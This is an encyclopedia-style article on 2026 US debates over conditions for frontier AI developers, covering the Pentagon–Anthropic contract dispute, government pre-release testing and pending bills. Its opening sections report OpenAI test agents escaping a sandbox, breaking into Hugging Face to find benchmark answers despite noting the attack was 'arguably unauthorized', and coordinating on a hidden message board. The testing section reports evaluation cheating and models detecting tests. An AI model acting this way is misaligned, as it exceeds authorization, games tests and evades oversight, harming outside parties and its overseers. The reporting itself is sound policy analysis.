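# Public benefit and national security conditions on frontier AI developers in US policy debates

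## How frontier AI companies came under scrutiny in Washington

Public benefit and national security conditions on AI developers are duties a company must accept to sell to the US government, release a model, avoid a penalty or keep a benefit. Governments have long imposed such duties on the makers of drugs, aircraft and weapons. During 2026, members of Congress, White House officials and several states proposed imposing them on the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some proposals address national security by requiring testing, outside audits, limits on who may buy a model, or access for government officials. Others would give the public a share of the money through stock, taxes or dividends.

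### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions or work as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators have mostly used computing power as a stand-in. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model or has started to. The law places heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

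A computing threshold is practical because a company knows before it starts training whether it will cross it. But computing power is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and better training methods can make a smaller model more dangerous than an older, larger one. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), OpenAI has asked for national rules based on capability.

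The companies at the center of the debate are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, also train large models, and many of the same proposals would apply to them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems that run its live service. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. To measure the full extent of those abilities, it had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out by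 exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test called ExploitGym. The test consists of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the solutions elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might be storing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gave a fuller account. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how a model had reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check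 this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. One agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

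OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. The security team rebuilt it and hacking tests resumed, but those leading the response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI began to stop the runs only after another alert on July 19. Its investigators also found that training had probably made the problem worse, since earlier versions of the model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around the limits of their environment.

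OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. At the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the incident raised important questions of governance. An obvious question is when rules should start to apply to a model. The model mainly responsible was a prototype in internal use, so a rule that takes effect only when a company offers a model to customers would not have covered it.

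By November there was another security worry, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces more capable successors, with little or no human work. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's development, along with milder evidence from OpenAI, persuaded many people in AI policy that the companies were getting close. The earliest dates being discussed were in the summer of 2027. The evidence came from the companies themselves and showed only faster research, which is some way short of research without people. Still, a growing number of members of Congress called for a ban.

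### Misuse, profits and jobs

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but someone could misuse the same skills by ordering an attack. In July, OpenAI concluded from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complicated attacks over long periods, moving through a network step by step. It also concluded from the break-in that models could do this against a real company and find new ways in without seeing the source code of the software they were attacking.

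These abilities are hard to restrict because defenders also want them, to find security flaws before attackers do. OpenAI filters what ordinary customers can do and gives vetted defenders wider access through a program that Hugging Face joined after the incident. This approach works for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon, and once people can download a model and run it themselves, its developer has little control over how they use it.

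The argument over money has a different history, and it gained specific figures when Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the end of that day.

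The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 and closed at $97.17, and it puts the company's closing value at about $1.75 trillion, above the total of about $1.3 trillion given elsewhere. Both totals use nearly the same share price, so they must differ in the number of shares, which is about 18 billion for the higher total and 13.4 billion for the lower. The higher count probably includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock options. The difference matters to anyone who wants the public to own part of Anthropic, because one percent of the company came to $17.5 billion on the higher count and $13 billion on the lower.

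The listing took place amid public anxiety that AI "threatens lives and livelihoods", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (Scripps News, 2026). Politicians had already begun to respond to the fear of lost jobs. In October, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, published a plan for a public jobs program, modeled on the New Deal, for people whom AI puts out of work. Proposals to tax AI companies or take shares in them respond to the same fear. Supporters argue that if AI moves income from workers to the owners of a few companies, the public should be among the owners.

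### Six ways to attach a duty

A government can use several legal routes to get what it wants from a developer, and much of the disagreement in Washington is about which one it should choose.

| Route | Why the company complies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing contract | It wants the sale | The Pentagon buys a model only if the developer accepts its terms on military use |
| License | It may not release the model without approval | An agency examines a new model and can refuse it, as the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug |
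| Statute | It faces fines or lawsuits if it breaks the law | California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans |
| Voluntary pledge | It values its reputation and its relations with officials | In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House to test models before release |
| Part ownership | The government votes as a shareholder, or simply collects dividends | The federal government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 |
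| Tax | It owes the money by law | Congress taxes AI profits and pays the proceeds to households |

The routes to imposing conditions on AI developers differ in who has to agree. Officials can negotiate a contract or a pledge in weeks, but the company can back out, and a later administration can drop the terms. A federal tax, or a license that every developer must obtain, needs an act of Congress. A company may offer the government shares, or a law may force it to hand them over.

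### Who decides

The White House can move fastest. In October it set up the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Pentagon has influence as a customer, and used it against Anthropic early in the year. The Commerce Department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025.

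The main congressional committees on this issue are Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce. The number of bills and drafts grew in the fall, and they included the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats objected to the act's preemption clause, which would displace state laws on the same subject. But Adam Thierer, a critic of state AI regulation, argued that no national deal was possible without preemption.

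The states matter in this dispute because they have already passed laws, and California is the most important of them. On November 18 it published a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that called for the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and to issue emergency orders shutting down a model when catastrophe is imminent. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations.

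AI companies lobby both state and federal governments. On September 9 OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules, including independent assessment and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and backed four California bills, two of which Newsom had signed the day before. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states set a standard that Congress can later adopt for the whole country. Stanciuc was more critical, saying that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

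### The midterms and the president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026. They will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44, counting two independents who sit with them, according to The National's *US midterms 2026* (2026). They reached 258 of the 435 House seats on November 22, the largest majority for either party in three decades, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. By December 5 they had at least 260. Republicans keep control until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who in October proposed "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts, is then in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

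Even so, Democrats cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. If President Trump vetoes a bill, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. With every member voting, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

So much depends on what the president will sign, and his statements have been mixed. When he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, which had required developers of the largest models to share test results with the government. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On September 14, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks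 later he announced the Super Intelligence Force.

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Over those two months, Trump changed his account of the danger much more than his view of binding law. A bill's sponsors could be encouraged by the word "guardrails", though he has not said which ones he would accept.

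### Timeline

- Early 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic clash over military use of Claude.
- July 16 and 21, 2026: Hugging Face discloses the break-in, and OpenAI then identifies its own models as the cause.
- September 2026: OpenAI asks Congress for binding safety rules, and the White House announces its accord on frontier AI.
- October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force. Cantwell publishes her framework, and Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs preview a bill with an "emergency switch" for shutting down models.
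- November 3, 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.
- November 18, 2026: California publishes its report on emergency orders and recursive self-improvement.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act; Beyer, Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy outline the SAFE AI Act; Anthropic's shares begin trading.
- In the course of 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a 50 percent public stake in AI companies, OpenAI offers shares, and Trump shows interest in government stakes.
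- January 3, 2027: The new Congress meets.

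## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded, as a condition of buying Claude, that Anthropic let it use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate without human control. When Anthropic would not drop them, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two federal courts and has won in one and lost in the other.

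### What the contracts allowed

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that Anthropic supplied through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's rules were looser for military customers than for the public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two lawsuits. By January 2026 the rules allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

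Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of blocking uses that violated these limits.

For two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

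### How the talks failed

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by instructing his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

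Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exception. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". For example, government agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individual people. If that is legal, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent it.

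Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 24 he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them.

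Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. According to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), some senators called this an "incoherent and extreme position" because it treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

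### The government's response

President Trump posted an order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. The order required every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

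A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also sell to the Pentagon, so the order as written would have made them choose between the two customers.

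Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

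A supply-chain risk designation keeps out suppliers whose products someone might tamper with. The Pentagon relied on two laws, according to a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of technology and includes risks from "any person".

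Neither law authorized everything in the two posts. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found no apparent statutory basis for Trump's government-wide order. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The government's lawyers also interpreted the designation under Section 3252 much more narrowly than Hegseth had, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. They said defense contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool to write software for a national security system. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and the government refused to agree to a court order against it.

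### Two lawsuits and their outcomes

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. It went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

| | Designation under Section 3252 | Designation under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
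| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the designation and both posts | April 8: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government's appeal against the March order was on hold until the other court ruled | On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin's August ruling dealt first with the technology. In his memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that a Claude model does not change once the Pentagon installs it and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Each update is an entirely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

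The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a future model with hidden flaws. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do this, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and criticized its terms in public.

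She concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, two days after he called the company an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. These facts are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

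Lin also found serious procedural faults. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted, and it learned the reasons only after it sued. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would work, but the record showed no sign that anyone had considered one. Lin ruled against Anthropic on one main point, holding that it had not shown that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

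The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

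In September Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected the constitutional claims. In their view, the designation came from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms and not from its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

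The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, since a court can find that "any person" poses a risk without calling an American company an adversary. But the two rulings also differ on why the Pentagon acted, and Lin's account fits the evidence better. Every frontier model is unpredictable, including those the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors, so unpredictability alone cannot explain why it excluded only Anthropic. The majority's reasoning depends on treating a refusal to accept contract terms as evidence that a supplier might tamper with its product.

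Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described different threats when it passed the law. The full court had not decided on a rehearing by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

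### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon argues that the president and Congress, rather than Anthropic, should decide what the military may do, because voters elect them. Amodei accepted much of this argument, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

Officers also need to know that the software they plan around will be available, and they do not want to argue with its supplier during an operation about what counts as autonomous. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

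The court record weakens the practical argument. Anthropic's limits could not stop Claude from working, and the phone call was a way to loosen a ban the Pentagon had already accepted. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. But the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to it.

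Anthropic's supporters reply that a company may choose what it sells, and hardly anyone disputes this. Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. If the two sides had only stopped doing business, the Pentagon would have bought from someone else and Anthropic would have lost up to $200 million. The disagreement is about the penalties Anthropic faced beyond that loss.

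Those penalties could deter other companies from refusing a demand or criticizing one. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner dropped Claude for a competing model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

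The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which had a trillion-dollar stock market debut in November, but a smaller developer might not have survived long enough to win an injunction.

After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That advice went further than what the government's lawyers had said Section 3252 required.

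Much of the criticism came from people who do not usually oppose the administration. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, criticized officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media. In the D.C. Circuit, more than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only one brief supporting the Pentagon, written by Thayer.

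### What other developers accepted

Since January 9, Hegseth's instruction has required developers to accept "any lawful use" in every new Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth banned Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement included the same two principles: no mass surveillance of Americans, and human responsibility for the use of force.

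The contract language that OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes and ties its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even where the law allowed the use. A defense secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons without asking Congress, so a limit that refers to that policy is weaker than a fixed one. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, but the contract language supports him on this point.

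A purchasing condition works best when the buyer has alternatives. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because its competitors were willing to sell on his terms. Mythos gave Anthropic back some leverage, because within weeks of the ban officials wanted access to the model for its hacking abilities.

### Attempts to write the limits into law

Congress could settle who decides by setting the limits itself. Elected officials would then have chosen the limits, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, began drafting a bill in March, and his office was considering passing it through the annual defense authorization bill, according to *Schiff steps into AI guardrail fight* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026).

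On June 8 Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- The Pentagon would have to disclose which commanders give orders to use force with autonomous weapons.
- It would have to keep records of how those decisions were made, including how it selects targets.
- Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would have to pass a review.
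- The Pentagon could not use AI to watch people engaged in constitutionally protected activities such as protests, or buy Americans' personal data for purposes the act forbids.

The bill's rules on weapons are looser than Anthropic's terms, which ruled out any use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The bill would allow autonomous weapons that pass the review and have a named commander responsible for them. On surveillance, the bill would make some purchases of personal data illegal, which addresses Amodei's complaint that the law has fallen behind the technology. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was preparing a separate bill on military AI.

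Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities should make it easier to get a hearing, but Trump could still veto a separate bill. The defense authorization bill is a more promising route because Congress passes one every year and vetoing it would also block the rest of the military's annual legislation.

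## Government testing before a model is released

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the government could use a model it bought. In the summer of 2026, other parts of the executive branch took an interest in whether new models could be released, and asked developers to submit their most capable ones for testing first. In June, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public for nearly two weeks while officials approved its customers one by one. No statute requires developers to take part, and a White House official denied that they need permission to release a model.

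### Two testing arrangements

The older arrangement is a set of agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation center. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plans, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

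Under these agreements, developers regularly give CAISI versions of unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. CAISI's researchers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. They also test how much it can do without human direction, to help judge whether people could lose control of it. CAISI can do some of this work in classified facilities, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

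The newer arrangement comes from an executive order Trump signed on June 2. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good enough at finding software flaws to threaten critical computer networks. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). In early May, some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block them, Axios reported (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

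The order took that approach. It told agencies to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
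3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out using this process to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports have described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves.

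The order also covers fewer dangers than the CAISI agreements. Hacking ability alone determines whether a model is a covered frontier model, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the lead. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, which it gained only after a draft in May, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

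### What the White House keeps secret

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. The Next Web reported that it would not describe the framework, name the companies that had seen it or give a starting date, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Both the benchmark and the score at which a model counts as covered are classified. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune a day later that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

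Classifying the benchmark makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an enemy might learn from them which weaknesses American officials fear most. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, since companies could learn how long a review may last, who makes each decision and how to contest it without learning anything useful for an attack.

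### How the government reviewed GPT-5.6

In June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

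OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release on June 26. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The company said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

The administration had lifted the limits by July 8, 12 days after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House official who spoke to Axios disputed that this was a "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed one.

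That describes the executive order correctly, but OpenAI had strong reasons to wait. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5, but only for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

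After this happened to its main competitor, OpenAI could hardly treat a White House request as optional. Its executives told reporters that the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* described a process that "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

At least one public release has in practice waited for government approval, and Anthropic needed approval to bring a model back. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

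It is unclear what standard officials applied to GPT-5.6, because the classified benchmark was not due until August. The 12 days are also a poor guide to how long testing takes, because officials were vetting customers as well as the model.

The order does not specify what happens after a bad test result. Officials can ask the developer to improve its safeguards, delay the launch or limit access to trusted partners for longer. If the developer refuses, the government has to use a power from outside the order, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic.

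### What a test can show

The American benchmark is secret, so the best public information about this kind of testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has run some evaluations jointly with CAISI. AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI test on a simulated company network that is small and weakly defended. AISI reported that the model finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

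AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's earlier ranges had contained a weak path for a model to find. Zero Energy has none, because AISI wanted to see whether a model could discover its own way in, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. AISI published the results on December 1:

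| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra once broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release the White House had slowed in June, failed every time.

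AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) acknowledges that the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a large company might have staff who notice an intruder and cut off access. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had planned. The results therefore show what the models could do to a well-built but unwatched network if someone got around their safeguards. An ordinary customer should be able to do much less.

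Even with these caveats, the results are serious and agree with OpenAI's own assessment. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results support the rating for both Astra models.

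AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model about a week later with safeguards on, despite its Critical rating. AISI's results became public two weeks after the launch.

### Where a test can mislead

A model that breaks into Zero Energy in run after run almost certainly has the ability to do so. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it may succeed with more computing power. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI has found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and OpenAI's agents tried to find the answers to a test at Hugging Face.

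A harder problem is that models may recognize when someone is testing them, partly from hints in the test environment. In an AISI experiment in April, an agent in a closed environment worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it.

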